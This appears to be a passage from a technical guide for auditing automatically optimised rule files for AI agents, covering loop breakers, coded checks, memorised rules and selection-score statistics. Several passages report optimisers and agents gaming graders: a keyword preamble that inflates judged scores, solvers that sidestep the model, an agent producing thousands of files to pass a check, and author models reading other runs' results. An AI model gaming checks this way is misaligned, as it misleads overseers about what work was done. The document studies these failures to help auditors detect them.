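More realistic figures come from RuleWorld, a benchmark that Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*. Its rules are deliberately arbitrary (entering a forest sets you on fire, for example), so a model can't answer from general knowledge. The model receives a pool of rules and a question that requires one or more of them. These are some of the scores, in per cent, with 1,000 plain-English rules in the prompt:

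| Model | One rule | Several independent rules | Chain of rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0 | 91.1 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 90.0 | 72.4 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100.0 | 76.0 | 28.0 |

GPT-5.5 did better with several rules than with one, which is odd, so small differences in the table probably mean little. But the drop on chains is too large and consistent to dismiss. In a chain, the conclusion of one rule becomes the condition for the next, so an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too.

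Accuracy also falls as the pool grows. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, averaged 45% with 100 rules and 30% with 1,000. A bigger pool also makes the prompt longer, so the comparison can't separate the effect of more rules from that of a longer context. When the prompt contained only the rules the question required, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1 scored between 74% and 90%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main challenge is to find the right rules and apply them accurately.

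A SkillOpt file probably contains a few dozen rules at most, and they make sense, so the 1,000-rule scores are too low to represent it. The 74% to 90% range is a closer match, but even there the models got at least one answer in ten wrong with no irrelevant rules present. The low scores on chains are especially worrying for loop breakers, because obeying one is a chain in which the agent must notice each event before it can count it.

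Shahmansoori (2026), in *PRECEPT*, gives a much starker figure. A rule can depend on several conditions at once, such as a parcel's destination, its safety class and the speed of delivery, and a model reading the rule in plain English has to interpret them all. If it interprets each one correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among N conditions is

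1 − pᴺ.

With p = 0.75 and N = 10, the formula gives a failure rate of 94.4%. Shahmansoori chose 0.75 as an illustration, so this is not a measured rate. For five conditions, the formula gives 76%. In the shipping experiments, which also used five, an agent that stored its lessons as written reflections got 55% to 75% of tasks right at the first try. That is better than the formula implies, even allowing for lucky guesses among the four available ports.

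The direction of the effect is still believable. PRECEPT stores each learned rule under an exact combination of conditions and uses code to look it up, so the model never has to interpret a matched rule. PRECEPT got 78% to 93% of the same shipping tasks right on the first try.

The most direct evidence on loop breakers again comes from small models. Gumaan found that a plain instruction not to repeat a failed call didn't reduce repetition, while describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the rise in the probability of repeating it. A frontier model would probably follow the instruction more often, but an auditor should measure that before relying on it.

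### When repeating is right

A loop breaker can also fire when it shouldn't. Suppose an agent starts a ten-minute software build and checks on it every minute. Each time, it runs the same command and is told that the build is still running. By any simple definition this is a loop, yet waiting is the right thing to do. Going by the description in *DeLoop*, OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, would treat the fourth identical check and reply as a sign that the agent is stuck. The harness in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* ends the run if an agent repeats an action more than three times on the same observation.

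A written rule may do better here, because a capable model can detect that it is waiting for something. But the rule may not help if "still running" counts as a failure.

In the microwave example, a strict ban on repeating actions would have blocked the first step of the solution. The larger model got Jev out of its loop by opening the microwave, which Jev had already done, and then taking the tomato out.

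To handle retries, Shahmansoori sorts failures into three classes. Hard failures occur when an option is impossible, such as a closed port. Soft failures include congestion or a busy service. Transient failures, such as timeouts, are worth retrying. PRECEPT's code bans any option that has produced a hard failure and, by default, any that has produced a soft one. That default guarantees the agent never retries a banned option, but a busy port may be free an hour later. PRECEPT can also carry over its list of failed options from earlier attempts, so an auditor should check whether bans ever expire.

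How often an agent should repeat a check also depends on the task. SkillOpt's ALFWorld file discourages the agent from rechecking things, while its spreadsheet file requires a final check of the saved workbook. Copying the ALFWorld rule into a spreadsheet agent's file could easily create a conflict.

### The same constraint as code

The simplest enforced loop breaker is a step limit. It ends any loop, but only after the agent has wasted its remaining steps, and it also stops productive runs that reach the limit.

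A repeated-state detector acts sooner. LoopRoute keeps a count for each pair of a state k and an action a, and it intercepts the next proposal when

count(k, a) ≥ 2.

The agent can therefore take an action twice in the same state, and the harness blocks the third attempt. The check needs no extra model call.

Most of the difficulty is in defining the state. LoopRoute builds it from facts such as the agent's location, what it is carrying, the known condition of objects and the actions available. It leaves out the step number and the growing history, because those change even in a loop. If a developer included a clock reading by mistake, no two states would match and the detector would miss every loop. The detector would also interrupt a build that was going well if the state left out the build's progress percentage.

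Yu and colleagues tested such a detector on ALFWorld without help from a larger model. The SkillOpt case lacks an isolated test of this kind. Jev alone solved 77.6% of tasks, Jev with Requery solved 82.8%, and Jev with Rank solved 88.8% at a slightly lower cost per task than Jev alone. Rank and Requery detect loops the same way, so the six-point difference between them comes from how the agent picks its next action, or from chance. The result doesn't transfer directly to GPT-5.4-nano with a written rule, but it makes it plausible that loop breakers contributed to SkillOpt's gain.

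The threshold of two rests on less evidence. Yu and colleagues compared thresholds of one, two and three on only 20 tasks per benchmark. On ALFWorld, the best and worst settings differed by a single task.

A detector also can't help with a mistake the agent makes only once. In a cooking game where the agent can permanently ruin an ingredient, GPT-6-Astra won all 100 games when it controlled every action. When Jev acted by default and GPT-6-Astra stepped in when Jev looped, the pair won 83, and all 17 losses followed an irreversible action by Jev.

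Breaking a loop can cause an irreversible mistake. In the same game, Jev alone won 54 times, ran out of actions 43 times and lost 3 times through an irreversible action. With Rank, it won 66 times, ran out of actions 21 times and lost 13 times. The net effect of adding Rank was 22 fewer stuck games, 12 more wins and 10 more losses. That is a good result in a cooking game, but it might be a terrible one for an agent that can delete files, because such an agent is often safer when it is stuck than when it tries its next idea.

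| Form of the constraint | What it catches | What it gets wrong | Cost | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the rule file | Potentially any loop, including ones that vary in wording or detail | The model may not notice, count or classify correctly | A few tokens in every run | That the sentence is in the context; compliance only by running the agent many times |
| Step limit | Every endless run, whatever the cause | Cuts off long tasks that are going well | All the steps before the limit | The number, and that the run ends there |
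| Repeated-state detector | Exact returns to a recorded state with the same action | Misses loops with small variations; may interrupt waiting | Someone has to define the state for each kind of task | The code, by feeding it made-up histories |
| Ban on failed actions | Any repeat of a listed action | Blocks retries that would now work; may miss a reworded version | Someone has to classify failures and decide when bans expire | The list, and that the harness rejects everything on it |

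Enforced rules need some procedure for removing them, because a system that enforces its rules applies a wrong one as reliably as a right one. When Shahmansoori changed the correct answers to the shipping tasks after training, PRECEPT's first-try success was 28%, against 40% for the agent with written reflections, because PRECEPT was still applying rules that were now wrong. It then deleted each rule after two consecutive failures and learned a new one. By the fourth encounter, its success rate had reached 83%, against 44% for the agent with written reflections.

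### Which rules can move into code

*StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a constraint that exists as "text that the model must remember" from one that exists as "a fact that the runtime must satisfy". In the second form, a program outside the model checks evidence such as files on disk, rather than accepting the agent's own report that it has done the work, and the agent can't go on to the next stage until the check passes.

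A written constraint qualifies for conversion only if it meets four conditions:

- **Decidability.** A program can tell whether the agent has satisfied it. "Write elegantly" fails.
- **Evidence.** Satisfying it leaves a lasting trace. "Think carefully about the alternatives" fails.
- **Timing.** It matters at a boundary between stages of the work, where the program can check it.
- **Deletion.** Someone could delete the original sentence without losing any of its meaning.

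The program then checks one of four things: the value of a field, whether the current state is on a permitted list, whether a count has reached a threshold, or whether the agent used only permitted tools. Applied to the ALFWorld file, the conditions might give something like this:

| Written rule | Version a program could check | What the text still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Use exact object names | The object in hand has the name given in the task | Little or nothing |
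| Remember visited places | No third search of one place while others remain unsearched | Suggest a sensible order |
| Lock in progress | The agent doesn't pick up an object that it has already delivered | Say when a delivery counts as finished |
| Break loops | No third identical action in an identical state | Help the agent choose something better |

The loop breaker doesn't fit these conditions well. StateGate runs its main checks between stages, but a loop happens within a stage, so the harness has to check every action, as LoopRoute's does. The rule also fails the deletion test, because "diversify search" includes advice that no counter can replace, so it is sensible to add the code and keep the written rule.

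Huang and colleagues back their approach with a short piece of mathematics. If an agent must satisfy m written constraints, and responds to each one independently with probability q₁, q₂ and so on, the chance that it satisfies them all is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ.

If a program does the checking, and each check goes wrong with probability δ, the chance is

(1 − δ)ᵐ.

With ten constraints, a model that responds to each one 95% of the time satisfies all ten in 60% of runs. A program whose checks fail 1% of the time satisfies all ten in 90%. Huang and colleagues describe compliance under code as certain, but that holds only when δ is zero. The two formulas have the same shape, so code does better only if its checks fail less often than the model does. Huang and colleagues also argue that code's advantage grows with the context, but this depends on q falling towards zero as the context gets longer,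 which they openly assume and don't measure.

The experiment covers one task, a security audit of software with a hidden flaw that let users bypass authentication. Of four set-ups, only StateGate found the flaw. With a single long prompt, the agent analysed six files and missed it. A staged workflow with weaker checks produced 25,232 readable source files, of which the agent analysed 19. StateGate's agent produced 178 and analysed them all. One task can't establish how often the method works, but the 25,232 files show that an agent can produce a lot of output to satisfy a check on the wrong quantity while doing little of the intended work.

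StateGate tests its own checks by deliberately corrupting simulated evidence and confirming that each check then fails. This exposes checks that would pass whatever the agent did, and any auditor could use the same method. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can make an agent open a file but can't make it understand what it reads.

### What to log

To test whether a written or enforced loop breaker works, an auditor should log at least three measures with and without the rule.

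The **repeated-action rate** is the number of actions that the agent took for at least the third time in the same state, divided by its total number of actions. Before counting, the auditor should put actions into a standard form, so that a call with its arguments in a different order still counts as a repeat. *TIDE* (2026) also distinguishes cycles from loops. An agent completes a cycle when it returns to an earlier state, and it is in a loop when it immediately repeats the same cycle. An agent that returns to a hallway to try another door has completed a cycle but may be searching well.

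The number of steps an agent takes to succeed can reveal waste that the success rate doesn't show. GPT-6-Astra solved all 134 ALFWorld tasks both when it controlled every action and when it only rescued Jev from loops, but runs averaged 9.5 steps in the first case and 27.1 in the second. Auditors should compare step counts only on tasks that the agent solved under both conditions. Otherwise, a loop breaker that rescues slow, difficult tasks will appear to make the agent slower. Auditors should also count failures separately, distinguishing runs that reached the step limit from runs spoiled by an irreversible action, because a loop breaker can turn one kind of failure into the other.

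**False stops** are interventions that prevent a repeat that would have worked. The auditor can first run a coded detector in a mode that only records when it would have intervened. If the agent then repeats the action and succeeds, that counts as a false stop. The tasks should include slow processes and temporary errors, because a benchmark like ALFWorld, where the world changes only when the agent acts, will hardly ever produce a false stop.

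A written rule leaves no record of when the agent applied it, so the auditor has to find the points in the trajectories where the agent gave up on an approach, restore the environment to that point if the harness allows it, and let the agent retry the abandoned action.

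## Telling general rules from memorised ones in the text

A memorised rule is right only because of particular cases the optimiser saw, so an agent can obey it every time and still gain nothing on new work. Some memorised rules are obvious from the text. The auditor should look for these first, because a simple program can do most of the searching.

### Names, numbers and copied phrases

The auditor searches the file for anything that points to a single case: names of people, companies and files, record numbers, dates, exact amounts, and wording taken from a training task. To find copied wording, the auditor needs the training tasks as well as the rule file.

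Wahi (2026) gives concrete versions of these checks in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report on several months of running systems that rewrite their own prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In Wahi's design, a language model called the Teacher reviews each proposed edit. The edit fails if the Teacher finds a run of about ten or more words copied from a training case, or an identifier that occurs in exactly one case, even if the copied text was useful.

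Wahi gives this job to a language model, but ordinary code could do it more reliably. A program can list every ten-word sequence that appears in both the rule file and a training task, and count how many tasks contain each unusual word. A shorter minimum would flag stock phrases, but a ten-word minimum can miss a lightly edited copy. If an optimiser copies a twelve-word clause and changes the sixth word, the longest matching run is six words.

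Worked examples need stricter checks because an optimiser can memorise a case by pasting it in as an example. Wahi requires every example to use placeholders for names, identifiers and dates, and to rebuild the pattern in invented material instead of quoting the case. Each example must also describe a scenario, state the principle that governs it, and then show one action that breaks the principle and one that follows it. According to Wahi, this structure is the most effective of the three requirements, because an example without a principle can teach only one case.

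Suppose a rule file for spreadsheet tasks contains the note "in the Harlow workbook, the date is in column F". A version rewritten as a general rule might describe a sheet with both an invoice date and a payment date, tell the agent to use the date named in the request, and give an example of a wrong choice and a right one. If the auditor can't find a general principle like this behind the note, it probably applies only to the Harlow workbook.

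A SkillOpt file will probably pass these checks even if its lessons are narrow, because the optimiser model is told not to hardcode task-specific values. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) report an example of such a lesson from running SkillOpt on a benchmark of biomedical analyses in the programming language R. In the second round, an edit added general checks on required files and table sizes, and success on new test tasks rose by 10 points. In the ninth round, an instruction to create a summary file "when required" was changed to require one for all tasks. Training success rose by 5 points and test success fell by 5.

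A search for exact names would have flagged the helpful edit, which mentioned a file called `summary.csv`. The harmful edit was faulty because it dropped a condition. An auditor should therefore also look for words like "always" and "all", and compare successive versions of the file to see whether an "if" or a "when" has disappeared.

Piao and colleagues also had a language model judge skills from their text alone. Its criteria included whether each skill described a reusable procedure or hard-coded details, and whether it made clear when its rules applied. For finished skills, the judge's ranking agreed with the test results in 108 of 126 pairs, or 86%. It was poor at predicting the effect of a single edit, and rated both of the edits above as harmful. Wahi found a similar problem with the Teacher, which approved six edits that lowered the agent's score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.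 These results suggest that reading is more reliable for comparing whole files than for approving single edits.

### Where a rule came from

Exact values aren't always a bad sign. Wahi's systems added some rules with thresholds and prohibitions that a practitioner would recognise as standard in the field. A ban on specific numbers would have removed them and made the prompt worse.

Wahi instead distinguishes rules by what they are anchored to. A rule anchored to instances depends on something true of particular cases in the evaluation set, such as a company's name or the exact wording of a clause. A domain-anchored rule depends on something that holds outside the set, and it would still be correct "if every case in that set were replaced tomorrow".

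A rule is hard to classify when it contains a number that could be either domain-anchored or memorised. Suppose a file for reviewing contracts contains the rule "Flag any initial term longer than 24 months." The rule is domain-anchored if 24 months is the limit in a professional standard, but memorised if the optimiser chose that number because three contracts that the agent got wrong all ran longer than 24 months. The wording is the same in both cases, so the auditor can't classify the rule without knowing where the number came from.

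Three cases are very weak support for a limit. If half of all the contracts run longer than 24 months, three contracts picked at random will all do so one time in eight. The optimiser can also notice many other features, such as a renewal clause or a foreign supplier. With twelve unrelated features, each present in half the contracts, the chance that at least one is present in all three failures is

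1 − (7/8)¹² ≈ 80%.

An optimiser that looks for a pattern in three failures will therefore usually find one, whether or not it means anything.

A rule learned from only three cases can still be right. The three contracts may have failed because they broke a professional standard, and the optimiser may therefore have rediscovered the standard's limit or come close to it. If the auditor finds 24 months in the standard, the rule has a justification that doesn't depend on the three cases, and the auditor can keep it and cite the source. If the standard gives 36 months, the auditor has found a mistake that rereading the rule would not have exposed.

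An auditor can trace a number in a SkillOpt file through the run's output folder by finding the first version of the file that contains it, then the patch that introduced it, then the batch of training tasks behind that patch. SkillOpt's prompts, which Yang and colleagues print in full, instruct the optimiser model to give its reasoning and count the failures of each type. These notes, and the model's estimates of support for each edit, help an auditor find the relevant cases, but they are the model's own account of its work, so the auditor should open the cases and count again.

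The count matters because a perfect record can rest on almost nothing. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, make this point about the memories that agents store between tasks. A simple success rate puts a memory that worked once in one attempt above one that worked 97 times in 100. They represent usefulness as a probability distribution instead, with a uniform starting point when there is no evidence. In the simplest version of that idea, the expected success rate after s successes in n trials is

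(s + 1) / (n + 2),

which gives 67% for the first memory and 96% for the second. An auditor can treat rules the same way, noting beside each one how many cases it applied to and how many it helped.

### Rules that fit the grader

A scorer-specific rule is right only because of how the benchmark grades answers. Testing on new tasks won't expose it if they use the same grader. The auditor has to imagine the same task with a different grader, such as a customer who opens the finished file and uses it.

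| Kind of rule | New tasks, same grader | Same tasks, new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-anchored | Still right | Still right |
| Memorised | Wrong, or right by luck | Still right on the old tasks |
| Scorer-specific | Still right | Wrong, or right by luck |

In an example Wahi describes, a language model graded the agent's explanations and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The optimiser added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those keywords, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding defects. A reader could easily mistake a similar instruction in a legal tool's rule file for house style.

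Rules about the form of an answer are harder to judge, because people often want a particular form. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested an 18-word skill on SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about supplied passages. The skill told the model to use only the passage and return the shortest span that answers the question. With a minimal harness, the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, rose from about 11% to 77%. But the scorer required an exact match. When Jin and colleagues checked only whether the response contained a correct answer, the model already scored 96.1% without the skill. The instruction is useful to anyone who wants only a bare name, but the 66-point gain isn't evidence that the model got better at finding answers.

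Two of SkillOpt's printed rules raise the same question, and the answers differ.

**Static values in spreadsheets.** The agent has a good practical reason to write calculated values instead of formulas. It edits workbooks with the Python library openpyxl, which saves a formula without calculating its result. Until a spreadsheet program recalculates the workbook, another script that reads the cell may find no value.

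This becomes a problem when someone asks for a formula. A person who requests an XLOOKUP probably wants a cell that updates when the source table changes. A fixed number may become wrong after the next edit without any warning to the user. Yet the longer version of the rule that Yang and colleagues describe applies even to such requests, as long as the grader reads cell values.

Yang and colleagues also include writing static values among the procedures that seem to transfer between the Codex and Claude Code harnesses. But the same benchmark grades the work in both, so the transfer doesn't show whether the rule helps the user or only raises the score.

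The rule is therefore a useful convention for ordinary requests, but it is scorer-specific for requests that ask for a formula, so an auditor should narrow it. A better rule would have the agent write the formula and get a spreadsheet program to calculate it before saving, so that the cell contains both the formula and its result. That version would need its own test, because it adds a step that could fail.

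The advice to prefer the strongest justified option fits the task, because these multiple-choice mathematics questions ask for the strongest true statement. A mathematician summarising a paper would also report the main theorem before its corollaries.

On the other hand, an exam coach might give the same advice to a student who couldn't follow the proof. The question writer has to make weaker and stronger versions of one result to use as options, and the right answer may tend to look a certain way. An agent could learn to recognise that look and choose the right answer without doing the mathematics.

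Jin and colleagues found that this benchmark offers a shortcut. In their test set, 53 of the 124 questions have the same correct answer option. An agent that always chose that option when it appeared would get at least 43% of the questions right without doing any mathematics. By comparison, GPT-5.5 scored 37.6% with no rule file in Yang and colleagues' tests.

They also measured how a learned skill performed on the two groups of questions. The skill came from Trace2Skill, and the agent was Claude Sonnet 5. Its score rose by 6.60 points on the 53 questions with the recurring option and fell by 4.93 on the other 71. Over the whole test set, the change was

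(53 × 6.60 − 71 × 4.93) / 124 ≈ 0.

The skill helped on one group and hurt on the other, so the average alone would have suggested that it did nothing. At 2,603 words, that skill was also far longer than SkillOpt's mathematics file, so the result doesn't show that SkillOpt's rule exploits the same regularity. But it gives auditors a reason to tally the correct answers in the training set before trusting any rule about choosing between options, and to score questions with a recurring answer separately.

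The mathematics rule is the easier of the two to defend. It applies only to questions that ask for the strongest statement, and the word "justified" requires support for the choice. But it would be a bad rule for an agent that reviews or writes proofs, because in a proof claiming too much is usually worse than claiming too little.

### Why a short file can still memorise

SkillOpt's mathematics file is only 379 tokens long, but the optimiser learned from just 35 training questions. That is almost 11 tokens per question, so even a file this short could have room for memorised answers.

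If each question has five equally likely options, its answer carries log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits of information. The whole answer key needs

35 × log₂ 5 ≈ 81 bits.

A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so the file can carry up to

379 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 6,300 bits.

That is 77 times what the key requires. The figure is an upper limit, because it counts every possible string of tokens, and most of those would be gibberish. Readable English carries much less information per token, but even at two bits per token, the file could hold about 760 bits, more than nine times the size of the key.

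The agent would also need to match answers to questions. A list with five tokens to identify each question and one for its answer would take 210 tokens. The optimiser added 225 tokens to the starting file, so even this clumsy list would fit in the added text.

Any reader would notice such a list, and it would be useless on the selection set, which contains other questions. The calculation shows only that the file's length does not prevent memorising. A more realistic danger is a shortcut that works on every question from the same source. "Choose the recurring option when it appears" takes seven words and would help on new questions too. Simple shortcuts take little space, so a limit on length does little to keep them out.

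The argument from length is stronger for SearchQA, which has 400 training questions with open answers. At two tokens per answer, an answer key alone would take 800 of the file's 857 tokens and leave almost no room for rules. A file full of readable advice therefore can't contain most of the answers, but it can contain a few, and one narrow sentence may be enough to do harm. *SkillEvoReg* (2026), which treats the repeated editing of skills as a learning problem, warns that a short edit can make an agent worse at some kind of task without making the skill much more complex.

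### A solver that passed on new cases

An optimiser that writes programs can go much further than one that writes sentences. In *JAMS*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sought to improve how software uses a frozen model to choose among fixed options. They optimise a program that decides how to present the options, how often to query the model and how to combine its replies. In a pilot study of eleven tasks, each with separate training and held-out cases, they let a coding agent rewrite this program without restrictions.

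One task was controlling household devices. The coding agent wrote a solver of about 250 lines that extracted the request, the room names and each device's state directly from the input, then worked out the answer with hand-written rules. It got 96.9% of the 64 held-out cases right. The solver never called the model in the run with the larger of two small models, and called it in only two cases in the other run. The search's starting procedure made 3,070 model calls and got every case wrong.

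The agent found similar shortcuts for other tasks, including lists of web hosts used for phishing and rules based on the field names in clinical-trial records. Together, the shortcuts raised the average held-out score from 60.6% to 82.3% with one model and from 62.8% to 83.0% with the other.

Hu and colleagues then ran the programs on JevBench, a benchmark that wasn't among the eleven tasks. None of the task-specific rules triggered on any of its 231 questions. Accuracy still rose by about three points, entirely because of the parts of the programs that queried the model.

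The held-out cases couldn't reveal the problem because they came from the same tasks as the training cases and shared their structure. This complicates Wahi's test, since the household solver would remain correct if someone replaced every case with another from the same source, yet it would be useless for a request in a different format. Whether the auditor should object depends on what the program is for. A company that controls only those devices might reasonably prefer the solver, which is fast, cheap and easy to inspect. In the main experiments, no procedure that relied on the model scored above 23.4% on that task. The solver was a failure for Hu and colleagues, who wanted a procedure that would work on unseen tasks. An auditor therefore needs a written statement of the work a rule is meant to cover before calling it general or memorised.

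A rule file made only of sentences can't answer a question without the model, but a skill package can include scripts. The auditor should check those scripts for the same kind of shortcut, and Hu and colleagues provide a checklist for this. For their main search, they had a second language model review each program against ten rules, without seeing its score. They first tried this review, together with some automatic tests, on the 26 programs from the pilot. The table shows how many programs broke some of the rules.

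| What the reviewer looked for | Programs flagged, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Answers worked out without the model | 26 |
| Tests for keywords or patterns in the task | 26 |
| Names, labels or constants from one domain | 26 |
| Memorised training cases or answer tables | 19 |
| Surface cues, such as an option's length or position | 16 |

The reviewer found no memorised cases in seven of the programs, so a search for copied material alone might have passed them. The review and tests rejected all 26 and accepted all three general-purpose programs that Hu and colleagues included as controls. Three controls are too few to show that the checks rarely reject good programs, because checks that wrongly rejected half of all good programs would still accept all three one time in eight.

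The checklist is also too strict for most rule files. It forbids all domain-specific vocabulary, which makes sense for a program meant to handle every kind of decision, but a file for contract lawyers ought to contain legal terms and limits. When the auditor finds such a term or limit, the next step is to look for its source outside the training cases.

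## Testing whether the rules hold on new tasks, models and software

A rule can pass every check on its wording and still fail on tasks the optimiser never saw, so detecting this failure requires running the agent on new tasks. SkillOpt does this twice, first on the selection set and then on the test set, and the two scores support different conclusions.

A selection score can be a sensible basis for choosing a file and still exaggerate how well that file will do, because the chosen file is the one that did best on the selection tasks. If several equally good files are scored on the same tasks, one will come out on top by luck, and its score will include that luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Luck is about as likely to lower the test score as to raise it, because the file was already finished when the agent first tried the test tasks.

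### How far off a selection score can be

Call a file's true score the average it would earn over all tasks of the same kind, and its measured score the average over n tasks picked at random. For one file written before anyone scored it on those tasks, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the measured score exceeds the true one by ε or more. That chance is at most

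e^(−2nε²).

With K files, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most K times as large. Setting K e^(−2nε²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) ).

So with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true score is more than ε below its measured score. This holds for all K candidates at once, so it also holds for the winner.

On ALFWorld and the mathematics benchmark, K is probably about 8. The training sets have 39 and 35 tasks, so one batch can cover either set, and four epochs give four ordinary candidates. The slow update adds three more, and the starting file makes eight. ALFWorld's selection set has 140 tasks. Yang and colleagues don't state the size of the mathematics selection set, but their default split is 2:1:7. With 35 training questions, that implies about 18 selection questions, and the 124 test questions fit the ratio.

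The table shows the margins for δ = 0.05, with SearchQA's larger run for comparison.

| Benchmark | Selection tasks (n) | Candidates (K) | Margin for a single file | Margin for all K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 200 | 44 | 8.7 points | 13.0 points |
| ALFWorld | 140 | 8 | 10.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Mathematics | about 18 | 8 | 28.8 points | 37.5 points |

The small number of tasks accounts for most of the margin, and the number of candidates matters much less. With eight candidates, a developer would need about 1,000 selection tasks to reduce the margin to five points.

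The bound guarantees very little on the mathematics benchmark. A file that scored 70% on 18 questions could have a true score of 33%, less than GPT-5.5 scores with no file. But the bound describes a worst case. In the ALFWorld run with GPT-5.4-mini, the chosen file scored 81.4% on the selection set, so the bound guarantees only about 68%, but the file scored 85.8% on the test set.

### What reuse does to the bound

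The bound assumes that all the candidates exist before anyone scores them. SkillOpt writes its candidates one at a time, and each depends on which earlier ones passed. Later candidates can therefore fit the selection tasks, even though the optimiser model never reads those tasks.

If the loop passed back only "accepted" or "rejected", an auditor could still count the possible files. For given training batches and random choices, the first candidate is fixed, the second is one of two files depending on the first result, and the third is one of four. Seven candidates therefore make 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 possible files, or 128 with the starting file. Putting K = 128 into the formula raises the margin to 17 points on ALFWorld and 47 on the mathematics benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) bases an acceptance method on this kind of count. The system that proposes changes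 receives only the decisions, and the method divides the permitted error among all possible sequences of decisions.

SkillOpt can give the optimiser more information than that, because its buffer of rejected edits records how far each one lowered the selection score. With 140 tasks, a rejected candidate can fall short by 0 to 140 of them, so a step has up to 142 possible outcomes, counting acceptance as one, instead of two. If the optimiser saw the exact outcome of every step, the same count would give a margin of 34 points on ALFWorld.

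In practice, less information leaks through the buffer, because SkillOpt empties it at the start of each epoch. ALFWorld and the mathematics benchmark have one batch per epoch, so no later step can read the buffer before it is emptied. The mathematics score fell by 2.4 points without the buffer, or three questions out of 124, but this may therefore be chance. SearchQA has ten steps per epoch, so the last step can use up to nine earlier results.

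*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* also points out that people who reuse benchmarks often overfit less than worst-case theory predicts. Hu and Tang (2026) measured this overfitting in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for three tasks: classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. Each loop ran for 20 rounds with four candidates per round, and kept a candidate if it scored better on a fixed selection set. They also scored the results on 600 items that the loop never used.

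The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than the score on the unused items with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. This inflation was well under half the maximum given by the simple bound for 81 files, which is 48 points with 16 items and 12 points with 256. Even so, on the bank queries, the reported gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while their true accuracy fell slightly.

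The mathematics selection set in SkillOpt is about as small as the smallest one in Hu and Tang. SkillOpt tries far fewer candidates, which should reduce the inflation of its selection score, but an auditor should still give that score very little weight.

A lucky score can also keep out a better file during optimisation, because each new candidate has to beat the current file's stored score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their data fit it, though they didn't isolate it as a cause. They also tried stricter acceptance rules, including statistical tests and a rule that chose a candidate on half the items and confirmed it on the other half. Neither approach beat keeping whichever file scored higher. A stricter rule may make the selection score more believable without producing a better file.

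### An untouched test set

Using a test set that nobody has used before avoids the selection problem, because only one file is scored (K is 1) and no result from those tasks has influenced it. The remaining error depends on the number of tasks. By the same formula, the margin is 3.3 points on SearchQA's 1,400 test questions and about 11 points on the roughly 130 tasks in each of the ALFWorld and mathematics test sets.

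An auditor can check a reported gain on unused items without the developer's help. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such items, which took a tenth of the resources used to score all the candidates. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still too large for judging small improvements, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

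A test set is no longer untouched once someone has used it to make a choice, which may have happened with SkillOpt's headline scores. SkillOpt's sweep of settings also gives a rough idea of how much results vary between runs. It includes batches of 40, of 56 and of the full training set. These should be equivalent for mathematics, which has only 35 training questions, yet the test scores were 61.3, 56.5 and 53.2. A test score therefore applies only to the file that was tested, and a new run of the optimiser needs a new test.

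Results from small test sets can look more convincing than they are. Wahi split 100 contract cases into 81 for training and 19 held out. The optimiser's edits raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones. Wahi considers this the only result in the report that supports a claim that the edits generalise, because such similar gains are unlikely to be a coincidence. But 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and rerunning an unchanged suite could typically change the result by one case. If two cases improved and none got worse, chance alone would produce a split that favourable one time in four. The result is encouraging, but an auditor would want several times as many held-out cases before relying on it.

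Wahi's other suites had four to eight held-out cases, so each case counted for 12 to 25 points. Wahi used those scores only to catch gross failures, and held out no cases from suites with fewer than 20.

Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, show how strictly a developer can run such a test. They had Claude Code write skills for a simulated two-armed robot working at a cluttered table. Claude Code saw a skill's results on one set of table layouts. On a second, hidden set, it learned only that the skill had not yet met the required standard. Once the skill was final, the system drew 100 new layouts and tested it on them only once.

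The precautions were necessary. In an earlier version without isolation, an audit found that the author model had read and copied code, notes or scores from other runs on the same machine in five of 58 runs. One starting draft was almost identical to an earlier candidate that had already been run on the hidden layouts. Bai and colleagues discarded those runs and restricted each author model to its own workspace. An auditor should check whether the optimiser had any way to access the test tasks or files influenced by them.

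Even their exam can't rule out rare accidents. A skill with no safety stops in 100 attempts could still have a true safety-stop rate of 3.6%. The same problem applies to a rule file for an agent that can delete records, since auditors can learn little from an average score over 100 tasks about a disaster that happens once in 1,000.

### An independent test on longer tasks

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested SkillOpt, GEPA and a third optimiser, SkillAdam, on harder tasks than those in SkillOpt's own benchmarks: repairing computer systems from a terminal, serving customers and running business workflows. The tests used two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna. Because such tasks are expensive, each selection set had at most 30.

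The sixteen new files the optimisers produced beat the starting file by an average of 0.1 points on separate test tasks. SkillOpt's results ranged from 11.1 points worse to 5.6 points better, and in one case it returned the starting file unchanged. The new files also made the agent read about 16% more input, mostly because it took extra turns to check its work.

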